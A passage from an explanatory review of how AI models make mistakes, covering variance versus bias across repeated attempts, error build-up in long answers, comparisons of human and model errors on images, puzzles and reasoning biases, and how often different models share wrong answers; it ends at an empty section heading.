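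The arithmetic is easiest to follow with squared distances. Write each answer as a row of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If the correct option is A, four possible models compare as follows:

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
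| A 95%, B 5% | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

*The Hot Mess of AI* uses a logarithmic version of the same split for its main results, and the squared version gave similar patterns. For programming tasks, the team recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed and compared that record with one in which every test passed.

The two middle rows have the same accuracy, but a vote among many attempts would correct the model that spreads its errors over three options and make the model that prefers B wrong every time. Asking repeatedly, as Schneier and Sanders propose, therefore reduces only the part of the error that varies. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Averaging several attempts divided the variance by the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. Repeated attempts are of little use when each one has lasting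 effects, such as deleting a file.

#### Length, difficulty and size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025. The clearest result is that when they sorted questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length throughout. In programming, it rose with the number of actions the model took.

Models write more on hard questions, so difficulty could have produced this pattern. To check, the team split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy. But when the team gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning on a question may therefore be a sign that the model has not settled on an answer, rather than the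 cause of the incoherence.

Model size had a less consistent effect. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy.

Faulty reference answers may explain some of the fall, since they make up a larger share of the recorded errors as models improve. If a model correctly answers a question 30 times but the reference answer is wrong, it appears to make the same mistake 30 times, which counts as bias.

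#### Objections to the study

Hägele and colleagues asked whether highly capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently, and took their results as evidence for the second. RobertM, in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that "incoherence" in this technical sense has little to do with the everyday word. The measure is a ratio that doesn't depend on how large the error is. In the table above, the best model has the highest error-incoherence. When a model's answers to a question vary between the right one and a single wrong one, the squared version of the measure equals the model's accuracy on that question.

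One of the study's authors, replying under RobertM's post, agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team also revised its blog post.

RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, still disagree about model size. RobertM thinks most of the experiments show error-incoherence staying the same or falling in larger models. Sohl-Dickstein says it rises with intelligence in two of three settings. One is a survey in which people rated how intelligent and how coherent various animals, organizations and AI models seemed. The other uses small networks trained to imitate a mathematical procedure. Neither measures the errors of a working language model, and the results for working language models are mixed. In their revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with size inconsistent and the effect of length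 the most robust finding.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions whether the correlation between longer reasoning and more scattered answers reveals anything about the models. A long argument may justify more of the answer options than a short one can, whoever is reasoning, and the extra scatter would then come from the questions. Even if this is right, the correlation still holds, so a user who sees unusually long reasoning has reason to run the task again and compare the answers.

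### Do errors build up over a long answer?

A model has more chances to fail on a long task. If each step independently succeeds 99.9% of the time, every step succeeds in about 90% of 100-step tasks and about 37% of 1,000-step tasks.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models repetitive tasks, such as long additions, without a calculator or other tools. The share of completely correct answers stayed high for short outputs and dropped beyond a certain length. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested the leading models of the time, including reasoning models, on puzzles that people find easy but tedious. The models failed on all of the puzzles once they were large enough.

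Such a drop can occur even if the error rate per step never changes. However, the errors in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* were not fully independent. Accuracy varied more between batches of trials than it would have if they were. The variance was at most about twice the expected amount for addition and letter replacement, and five to six times the expected amount for a kind of multiplication used in quantum physics.

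In factual writing, the error rate rises as the answer goes on. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had open models write long answers without a separate reasoning stage and used another model with web search to check each claim. On one set of questions, the share of unsupported claims from the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion weights, rose from about 11% at the start of an answer to roughly 28% by the end, a relative rise of about 150%. In the smallest model, the relative rise was 14%.

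Overall, 25% of the largest model's claims were unsupported, compared with 63% of the smallest model's. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable holds for the relative rise but not for the answers as a whole.

One unsupported claim also makes the next more likely. In the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, 29% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, and the rate was 1.7 times as high after an unsupported claim. Part of this difference could come from the subject matter, because an answer may move from well-known facts to obscure ones. Chakrabarti therefore intervened after the first unsupported claim, using a stronger model to steer the weaker one away from words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. This removed 35% to 74% of the later unsupported claims, which suggests that early choices do contribute to later errors. The method isn't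 a practical fix, since anyone who has the stronger model could use it to answer the question instead.

The results are different for long practical tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) compares the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time with the length it completes 50% of the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a person. If the risk of failure per hour is constant, the 80% length is about 0.32 times the 50% length. The ratio was close to that for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It has been about 0.2 from GPT-4 onward, which corresponds to a risk that falls as the task goes on, and it is 0.04 for people.

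If a model's risk of failure falls as a task goes on, more of its failures come early, which makes it less reliable on short tasks than a constant risk would imply. Anthropic's Mythos succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks. If the task length for 80% success is 0.2 times the length for 50%, Mythos reaches 80% at about 3 hours, whereas a constant risk would put it at 5. Mineault and colleagues attribute the change in risk to the additional training that models now receive after pre-training, which may help them recover from mistakes. The same ratio would also arise if some tasks were beyond the model at any length and the rest were fairly safe. The risk would then appear to fall only because failures on the impossible tasks come early.

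### Are AI errors scattered evenly?

Schneier and Sanders claim that AI mistakes do not cluster around topics, but this fits the evidence only if "topic" means a school subject or a similar heading. Error rates differ greatly between Einstein's birthday and Adam Kalai's, and between a likely and an unlikely message in the same cipher, even though each pair belongs to a single topic. Errors that could seem random when a model's answers are grouped by subject would show a pattern if the same answers were grouped by how often the fact appears in print or how many steps the task takes.

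The claim that models make mistakes at seemingly random times is better supported. On hard questions that require long reasoning, much of the error changes from one attempt to the next. But the chance of failure still depends on the question, and when a model is asked for an obscure person's birthday, it is close to 100% on every attempt.

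## Do models and people make the same mistakes?

Model errors concentrate on certain inputs, such as rare subgroups and obscure facts. People also find some inputs harder than others, and researchers have compared the two patterns item by item. The first large comparisons were in object recognition. Most similar studies of reasoning date from 2025 and 2026.

### Recognizing objects

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Such networks, which scan a picture with small filters, were the usual image classifiers at the time. People and networks both label about 96% of ordinary photographs correctly, which leaves few errors to compare. The main tests therefore used 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people saw each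 picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair.

On the cue conflict images, error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, whose designers modeled it on the primate visual system, reached only 0.066 with people, and its errors were much closer to those of ResNet-50 (0.711). AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, reached 0.080 with people. On these images and on the line drawings, years of progress in accuracy had not made the networks' errors more human-like. On silhouettes, however, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did make more human-like errors.

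Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the comparison with 52 models, 17 kinds of altered image and 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers in a darkened laboratory. The best models now matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the 17 image sets, but whether they also made human errors depended on the alteration:

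- On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue conflict images and blurred images), people were still more accurate than the models. A model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly.
- On the other twelve, which included added noise, rotation and reduced contrast, the models were more accurate than people. Here the more accurate models were no more human-like than the rest.

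A model's training data mattered more than its design. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures paired with text, came closest to people, and a conventional network trained on 940 million images was close behind. The amount of data was not enough on its own, since Noisy Student learned from 300 million images and was far more accurate than people, but its error consistency with them was poor. To find out what made CLIP different, the team trained one ordinary network on labels that CLIP had produced and another with CLIP's method. Neither did well on the altered images, so neither CLIP's labels nor its training method alone explains its results.

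#### Is the gap real?

The contrast between the five sets and the twelve may be partly arithmetic, because error consistency cannot be high when two systems differ widely in accuracy. In the 2020 experiment, people identified 75% of the silhouettes and the networks 54%. With those averages, error consistency cannot exceed about 0.56, even if a network fails on every silhouette that a person fails on. This limit rises as a model's accuracy approaches the human level and falls again once the model overtakes people. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually have similar accuracy, so the limit is usually higher for them than for a person and a model.

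Klein and colleagues reanalyzed the 2021 data and resampled the answers 10,000 times. People still agreed with one another more than models agreed with people, but the ranking of the models was less certain. On average, a resample kept about 94% of the pairs of models in their original order, so the top of the list can be told apart from the bottom, but every model's confidence interval overlapped with its neighbors'. The researchers found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision models by their resemblance to the brain. A CLIP model came first, and any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

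Another objection is that an average over all the images mixes slight distortions with severe ones. Xu and colleagues therefore sorted the 2021 data by how hard people found each of 65 combinations of distortion and strength:

difficulty score = (average score on distorted images − average score on undistorted images) / standard deviation of the scores on undistorted images

The scores are people's accuracies converted to log-odds, so a lower score means a harder condition. The conditions fell into four groups. Xu and colleagues left the hardest group out of the comparison because people were only guessing. Under both mild and strong distortion, no model overall came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with one another.

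Which models were most human-like depended on difficulty. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers, a newer design that relates all parts of a picture to one another, but under strong distortion they were less so. Models trained on pictures and text together ranked high in both cases. These results reuse the 2021 answers, with four people per condition, so they do not independently confirm the gap. Sorting by human difficulty also does not remove the differences in accuracy between people and models.

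People and models were more alike in how they misread an image. On mildly distorted images that both got wrong, several models gave the same wrong label as a person almost as often as another person did. Xu and colleagues call this a false lead, meaning that the distortion hides the real object and suggests one particular alternative.

#### Learning from people's labels

A classifier can learn from people's labels without picking up their pattern of errors. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2025), Liu, Wei and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Online workers had given each photograph three labels, about 82% of which were right. The team trained 13 classifiers on 40,000 photographs with these labels, using methods that limit the damage from wrong ones, and tested them on another 10,000. The classifiers scored between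 84.5% and 90%, which was better than the workers. Their mistakes tended to be similar to one another's but different from the workers'.

Liu and colleagues calculated what a perfect selector could gain from this difference. One classifier was right on 85.0% of the photographs and one set of human labels on 81.9%, and at least one of the two was right on 95.8%. When they paired the same classifier with a second one that scored 90.0%, the figure was only 92.3%, so the human labels added more correct answers despite being less accurate. From these figures, error consistency is about 0.1 between the classifier and the human labels, and about 0.56 between the two classifiers. Some of the difference may come from inattention, because careless workers make random errors that match nobody else's.

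The study also tested whether photographs that are hard for classifiers are hard for people. People's accuracy, estimated from a fitted line, was only about 8 percentage points higher on photographs that every classifier got right than on photographs that none got right. The link was strong in the other direction, with classifiers doing clearly worse on photographs that people took longer to label or disagreed about. The two results are compatible if the photographs that people find hard are mostly unclear, and therefore hard for classifiers too, while classifiers also fail on many photographs that people find easy.

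The choice of test images can affect how human and machine errors compare. In a 2016 study, researchers cropped photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. Cropping slightly further at that point lowered people's success rate by 71 percentage points, but that of the algorithms by only 14. The researchers concluded that human vision relies on features that the algorithms lacked. Funke and colleagues describe a 2019 study that instead used crops chosen at the point where a neural network failed. The network's success rate then dropped fairly sharply, while people's dropped little. When researchers choose images near the point where one side fails, only that side will appear to fail suddenly.

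### Rebuilding the rule behind a wrong answer

A wrong label on a photograph reveals little about how someone arrived at it, but a wrong answer to a puzzle reveals more if the answer is detailed. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied errors on ARC, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in every cell. In one puzzle, the rule is to color every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red.

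The human answers come from H-ARC, which tested more than 1,700 people. LeGris and colleagues removed answers that looked like slips, such as grids with only one or two wrong cells, and answers that merely copied a grid from the puzzle. That left 7,402 wrong attempts. For each distinct wrong answer, they searched for a rule that would produce it:

1. They started from a short program that solves the puzzle correctly, written in a language with 160 operations such as "rotate" and "fill".
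2. They showed a language model the wrong answer and had it propose changes to a few lines of the program, with a limit of eight.
3. They ran each changed program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, with up to two cells of tolerance on larger grids.

The last step prevents the language model from giving a plausible explanation that does not produce the answer. The programs reproduced 49% of the human attempts. The team could run a search through all 16 million possible one-line changes on half of the puzzles, where it reproduced only about half as many errors as the programs did.

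They then collected errors from two open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, testing the latter at three levels of reasoning effort. Each model made ten attempts at each of 400 puzzles. The strongest models now solve nearly all such puzzles, so there are few errors to study, but these two still made plenty. People solve about 60% on the first attempt.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong attempts reproduced | Extra shortening | Errors from the wrong feature |
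|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51% | 12% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 54% | 19% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 59% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 63% | 29% | 43% |

The last two columns cover the 56 puzzles on which people and every model setting made at least one error.

#### Three habits in common

Both people and models oversimplify. The programs that produce their wrong answers are shorter than the correct programs, partly because the search that finds them can replace or remove lines but not lengthen a program. LeGris and colleagues measured this effect by running the same search on correct answers. On the puzzles with handwritten solutions, the programs for people's wrong answers were 19% shorter than the originals and those for their correct answers were 5% shorter, so the errors account for 14 percentage points of the shortening.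 In one puzzle, the correct program tries eight rotations and reflections of a pattern to find the one that fits its surroundings. Two of the common wrong answers each match a program that always applies the same one.

People also adopt rules that fit only some of the examples, which account for 21% of the reproduced human errors. In the puzzle with the red shape, the most common wrong answer matches a program that colors the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but fails for the third. A further 1.7% of the human errors come from rules that fit every example and differ from the official rule only on the test grid, so these solvers were arguably not wrong.

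In people, these partial rules fit the first examples on the screen more often than the last ones. This may be because people settle on a rule early and stop checking, or because puzzle designers put the simpler examples first. Among the models, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort showed the same pattern. Partial rules made up a larger share of the better models' errors, rising from 20% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort to 40% for Qwen3.5-27B.

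Both people and models most often go wrong by using the wrong feature, such as choosing a shape by its position when the rule depends on how common the shape is. This mistake accounts for 45% of the reproduced human errors and 43% to 64% of the models' errors.

These figures cover only the errors that the search could reproduce. Because the search cannot lengthen a program, it is likely to miss errors that come from applying a rule more complicated than the right one. This limit applies to both people and models, so it may make them look more similar than they are. A language model assigned the errors to categories. In a check with 148 deliberately constructed errors, the whole procedure recovered the intended category at most 76% of the time, mainly because different mistakes can produce the same wrong grid.

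#### Similar errors on different puzzles

LeGris and colleagues looked for finer differences by training statistical classifiers to tell from the changes in a program whether a person or a model had made the error. They compared errors within the same puzzle, so the classifiers could not succeed just by recognizing the puzzle. With all the model errors pooled, AUROC was 0.65 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers did better for GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort, the two settings less accurate than people (0.68 to 0.77). For the two settings more accurate than people, their scores of 0.57 to 0.63 were not reliably better than guessing.

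The classifiers relied on many weak signs. Extra arithmetic steps appeared in about 5% of human errors and 10% to 16% of model errors. People more often left out a single drawing or coloring step, which happened in about 12% of human errors and 2% to 9% of model errors.

People and models mostly fail on different puzzles, although their errors are hard to tell apart. Across the 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. Half of the comparisons between settings involve GPT-OSS-120B at two levels of effort, which probably raises the upper end of that range, but even 0.49 is well above 0.34.

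These results do not conflict, because a person and a model can make the same kinds of mistakes on different puzzles. Suppose each fails 20 of 100 puzzles and makes half of those errors by relying on the wrong feature. They may still fail on entirely different puzzles. If the person notices position first, they will go wrong on puzzles where position happens to fit the early examples, while a model that relies more on counting will go wrong where a count happens to fit.

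Someone checking a model's answer to such a puzzle could therefore usefully test the model's rule against every example. How hard a puzzle seems to them would be a poor guide to whether the answer needs checking.

A shortage of training data can also make items hard for a model. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked six models and 160 native speakers for the plurals of invented words, such as "sottle". Overall, the models were about as accurate as people, but they were more accurate in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek. Catalan and Spanish have almost the same score on the study's scale of grammatical complexity, so complexity does not explain the difference in accuracy between them. Spanish has about 60 times as many speakers as Catalan, and presumably far more text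 for a model to learn from.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Psychologists have documented systematic errors in human reasoning for decades, and researchers have tested language models for the same errors. One is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. For example, someone might accept the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers. People accept such arguments more readily than equally invalid ones with implausible conclusions, and they reject valid arguments whose conclusions they don't believe. Belief bias is a type of content effect, in which the subject matter of a problem changes the answer when only its logical form should matter.

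Two 2024 studies cited in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found this bias in language models. In one, the content of the problem affected models' answers to syllogisms (short arguments with two premises, like the one about roses) and to a card puzzle that psychologists use to test logic. In the other, models choosing among possible conclusions favored the plausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises.

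The bias persists in many later models:

- *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) scored each syllogism separately for validity and believability. Most of the models tested did better when the two agreed.
- *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a research competition on this problem, reports a strong content effect in the small model Qwen 3 4B. It also warns that the competition's measure is so sensitive, and the sample so small, that a system with high accuracy and little bias can receive too large a penalty.
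- *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of problem, the models showed significant confirmation bias, the tendency to favor what one already believes.

Content also affects people and models in similar ways on everyday questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that both were more accurate with compass directions when a question concerned distant things such as cities and mountains, and with "left" and "right" when it concerned nearby things such as paintings in a room. The paper points out that if this kind of sensitivity showed that language models do not really reason, as critics have argued, it would show the same about people.

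#### Biases in judgment and choice

Models do not reproduce every human bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested six of them in seven models from four developers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used 30 short management scenarios, each in two versions. The second version adds something that should not affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number before an estimate. The models answered on a scale with 7 or 11 options, and the bias score is the shift between the two versions as a share of the scale:

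bias score = ± (average answer with the manipulation − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

Kraishan gave a shift a positive score if it was in the direction typical of people. For example, if people tend to move upward and a model moves from option 4 to option 6 on an 11-point scale, the model's score is 0.2.

Of the six biases tested, only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, went in the human direction. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and the tendency to stick with a failing project leaned the opposite way in all seven models. Availability, which is judging something likely because examples come easily to mind, was absent. Each bias had only five scenarios, and only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. A reversed bias is still a kind of error, because something irrelevant changes the answer, but a reviewer expecting the human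 mistake would look in the wrong direction.

Other results on anchoring are mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found less anchoring in reasoning models, and one from 2026 in which stronger GPT models kept the bias even when told to ignore the anchor. It also cites an early case in which GPT-3 made the "Linda" error of judging a woman more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

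### Why would models share human errors?

#### Imitation

Language models learn from human writing, which includes faulty reasoning, so they might simply copy human mistakes. If copying fully explained the content effect, a network trained without human text would not show it.

In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on artificial problems about order, such as inferring that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B ranks above C. One order appeared very often in training, much as the relative sizes of familiar objects recur in everyday experience. The team then gave the networks statements that reversed this order. When the networks had to answer at once, they mostly followed the familiar order, and except for neighboring items, they agreed with the new statements less often than they would have by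 chance. When they could work through the statements step by step, they increasingly followed them.

A content effect can therefore arise even when there are no human errors to copy. The network only needs to have learned something well and to draw on it when answering quickly. A language model gets that knowledge from human text, but the text can be accurate.

Imitation may still add to the effect. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), which presents a set of Japanese syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, suggests that fine-tuning on human preferences may reinforce reasoning that agrees with people's beliefs. Kraishan cites earlier work in which fine-tuning a model to follow instructions introduced biases that the base model did not have. But simple copying does not fit Kraishan's own results, in which four biases ran in the opposite direction to people's, or those of Liu and colleagues, whose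 classifiers learned from people's labels and still made different mistakes.

#### The structure of the task

Some tasks may make certain mistakes likely for any solver. For example, Russin and colleagues found that after forty people learned the order of seven items by trial and error, they compared two of the items more accurately if the two were far apart in the order. When the same people had to work out the order of new items from written statements, they were less accurate if the items were far apart.

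People comparing items in a remembered order confuse neighbors more easily than distant items, because remembered positions are slightly imprecise. When they have to work out the order from written statements, distant pairs are harder because they take more steps, and each step can go wrong. Fifteen of 18 language models showed the same reversal. They compared familiar things, such as the populations of countries, more accurately when the items were far apart, but distance made them less accurate when the order came from new statements about people's heights.

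The false leads in distorted photographs and the errors on puzzles whose first examples fit a simpler rule may have a similar cause. But the structure of the task can't explain every error, because people and models mostly fail on different ARC puzzles (the correlation is about 0.3).

#### Limited effort

People and models may also settle for an answer that seems good enough because finding a better one takes more work. The best evidence comes from GPT-OSS-120B, because its weights are the same at every effort setting and only the amount of reasoning changes. The programs behind its errors were 29% shorter than the controls at low effort and 19% shorter at high effort. With more effort, its rules also more often fit some of the examples. Russin and colleagues' networks needed extra steps to overcome the familiar order, and *DERELAB* reports that extended reasoning suppressed confirmation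 bias in the model Qwen3-32B.

More reasoning does not always help. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models told to reason step by step about syllogisms often gave logical-looking arguments that those with believable conclusions were valid and those with unbelievable conclusions were invalid. Their short, prompted explanations may work less well than the long reasoning that newer models learn in training.

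Kraishan tested such reasoning models and still found them no less biased than comparable models answering without reasoning. Their bias also did not reliably fall as they reasoned more. But the amount of reasoning varied less than planned, since GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (pieces of text) whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192.

The type of task may explain the difference. A syllogism or an ordering problem contains everything needed to reach the right answer, so additional steps can correct a first impression. A management estimate can't be worked out this way, and a model can reason about it at length while still starting from the irrelevant number. A different instruction, to restate every number before answering, looked more promising in Kraishan's study. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, although with so few scenarios the drop could be due to chance.

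## Do different models make the same mistakes as one another?

A user who distrusts one model's answer can ask a model from another company, but this helps only if the two don't make the same mistake. In LeGris and colleagues' puzzle study, the models' success rates matched each other better than they matched people's, but the study covered only two models. Other researchers have compared the errors of hundreds of models.

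### How often do wrong answers match?

Kim and colleagues used question-by-question results from two public leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, mostly covers open models and questions with ten options. The other, Stanford's HELM, includes the best-known commercial models and uses MMLU questions with four options. They calculated the same-wrong-answer rate for each pair of models, then used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others fixed, to find which pairs match most.

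| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average same-wrong-answer rate | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Rate for random choice among wrong options | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |
| Increase if the developer is the same | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Increase if the base architecture is the same | 0.076 | not known |

On HELM, models' accuracy matters more than their developer for how often they give the same wrong answer. According to the regression, when two models of average accuracy are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the rate is about 74%. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raises the rate only from about 40% to 45%.

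Models from different companies can make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two models.

Goel and colleagues studied 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard with CAPA, their chance-adjusted measure of agreement. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and using a different network design, Mamba, did not seem enough to prevent it.

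Both measures therefore show that models share more wrong answers than random choice would produce, and that the overlap grows with accuracy. Both studies used Hugging Face results on the same test, MMLU-Pro, so their evidence is not fully independent. Both also assume that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

### What else could cause the overlap?

Kim and colleagues controlled for developer, accuracy and, where known, architecture and size. Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy and excluded pairs of models from the same developer. Neither study's baseline accounts for faulty reference answers, tempting wrong options or differences in question difficulty.

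#### Faulty reference answers

*Lie to Me* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.7% of MMLU's reference answers are wrong. Suppose two models are both marked wrong on 220 of 1,000 questions and give the same answer on 132 of them, a rate of 0.60. At that error rate, at most 67 of the matches could be correct answers that the faulty key marked wrong. Excluding all 67 would leave 65 matches out of 153, or 0.42, and remove about two thirds of the gap between 0.60 and the 0.33 expected by chance.

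*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on 1,500 questions about images. On 8.9% of the questions, every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, and it was not the reference answer. Human reviewers had found faulty labels in that test at a similar rate. But models that share a mistake can also give the same answer when it differs from the key, so agreement alone doesn't show whether the models or the key are wrong. Ding gives an example from GPQA where the key is B and all four models answered D, and someone has to work through the question to find out which answer is right.

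Models also share errors on questions that aren't multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. After allowing for extreme values, two models' average errors on the same questions had a correlation of about 0.65. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but leaving those questions out changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

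#### Tempting options

Favoring the same answer positions explained little of why models gave the same wrong answers in one test. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks* shuffled each model's answers between questions, which keeps the model's preferences for particular letters but breaks the link between answer and question. When two models were both wrong, their answers matched 64% to 74% of the time before shuffling and 26% to 27% after.

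*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions on which models succeed or fail together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for answering with certain letters, which came mainly from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Little else remained, and Ali traced most of that to the same model and to two pairs of near-duplicates.

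An option can also be tempting because of its content. Tieman and Markou used a measure that accounts for this and still found more shared errors than expected across 38 models and ten tests. The average excess was about 0.09 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the expected overlap and 1 is the largest possible. Their calculation uses each model's overall error rate, so part of this excess may come from questions that are hard for every model.

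The excess was largest for models that write alike. To measure how alike two models write, Tieman and Markou took their answers to unrelated, open-ended questions and measured how much space was saved by compressing both models' texts together, as a computer compresses a file. After they corrected for the characters used, the excess was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference.

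#### Hard questions

Two accurate models may fail on the same questions simply because they get only the hard ones wrong. Goel and colleagues checked this briefly and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested it more thoroughly in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

A reanalysis of both leaderboards used a statistical model similar to the Rasch model, which adjusts for difficulty. It treated every answer option as a separate item, so it also accounted for how tempting each wrong option is. With this adjustment, the excess agreement between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

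This does not prove that the models err independently, because each question's difficulty is estimated from the same models' answers. If every model gets a question wrong for the same reason, the question merely looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have much in common, they found almost no excess agreement. They found it once they added other developers' models, because some of those answered the seemingly hard questions correctly.

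A more detailed analysis of the Hugging Face data split the models into two clusters, which followed developer and model family instead of subject matter. Jo and colleagues therefore conclude that some of those models share errors for reasons other than difficulty. They consider the HELM data too uniform to support a conclusion either way.

Difficulty can also be measured by how much people disagree about an item. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had also labeled. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, 22 points lower than if their errors had been independent. Difficulty measured this way explained about 7% of that gap. Finer grading and two further sets of items raised the share to at most about a third.

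Kohli's correction probably removes too little, because people's disagreement only weakly predicts what is hard for models. Jo and colleagues' correction may remove too much, because it counts any misconception that all the models share as difficulty. The share of the overlap due to similar training lies somewhere between the two estimates.

Checking one model's answer against another's doesn't catch a mistake that both make, whether they learned it from similar data or the question would mislead anyone. But if both models are marked wrong because the reference answer is faulty, their shared answer may be correct.

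### Forecasts and the luck of the outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. An error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single forecaster, with errors three to five times as correlated as people's.

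But each outcome is partly a matter of luck, and that luck enters every forecaster's error. Suppose many events each have an even chance of happening. Two forecasters both aim for 50%, and each misses by an independent random amount, typically 20 percentage points. When an event happens, both forecasts are too low by about half, and when it doesn't, both are too high by about half. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to each error and the forecaster's own miss contributes 0.04, so

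error correlation = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

These two forecasters share no mistake, yet their errors are more strongly correlated than those of the three models.

A fair comparison would use people's errors on the same questions, because those errors would contain the same luck. Spiro instead takes the human correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 from a 2014 paper rather than calculating it for Metaculus forecasters, so the claim that models' errors are several times as correlated as people's is unsupported. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of a shared error, because luck in 568 outcomes would usually shift such an average by only about 2 points.

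### What happens when models vote?

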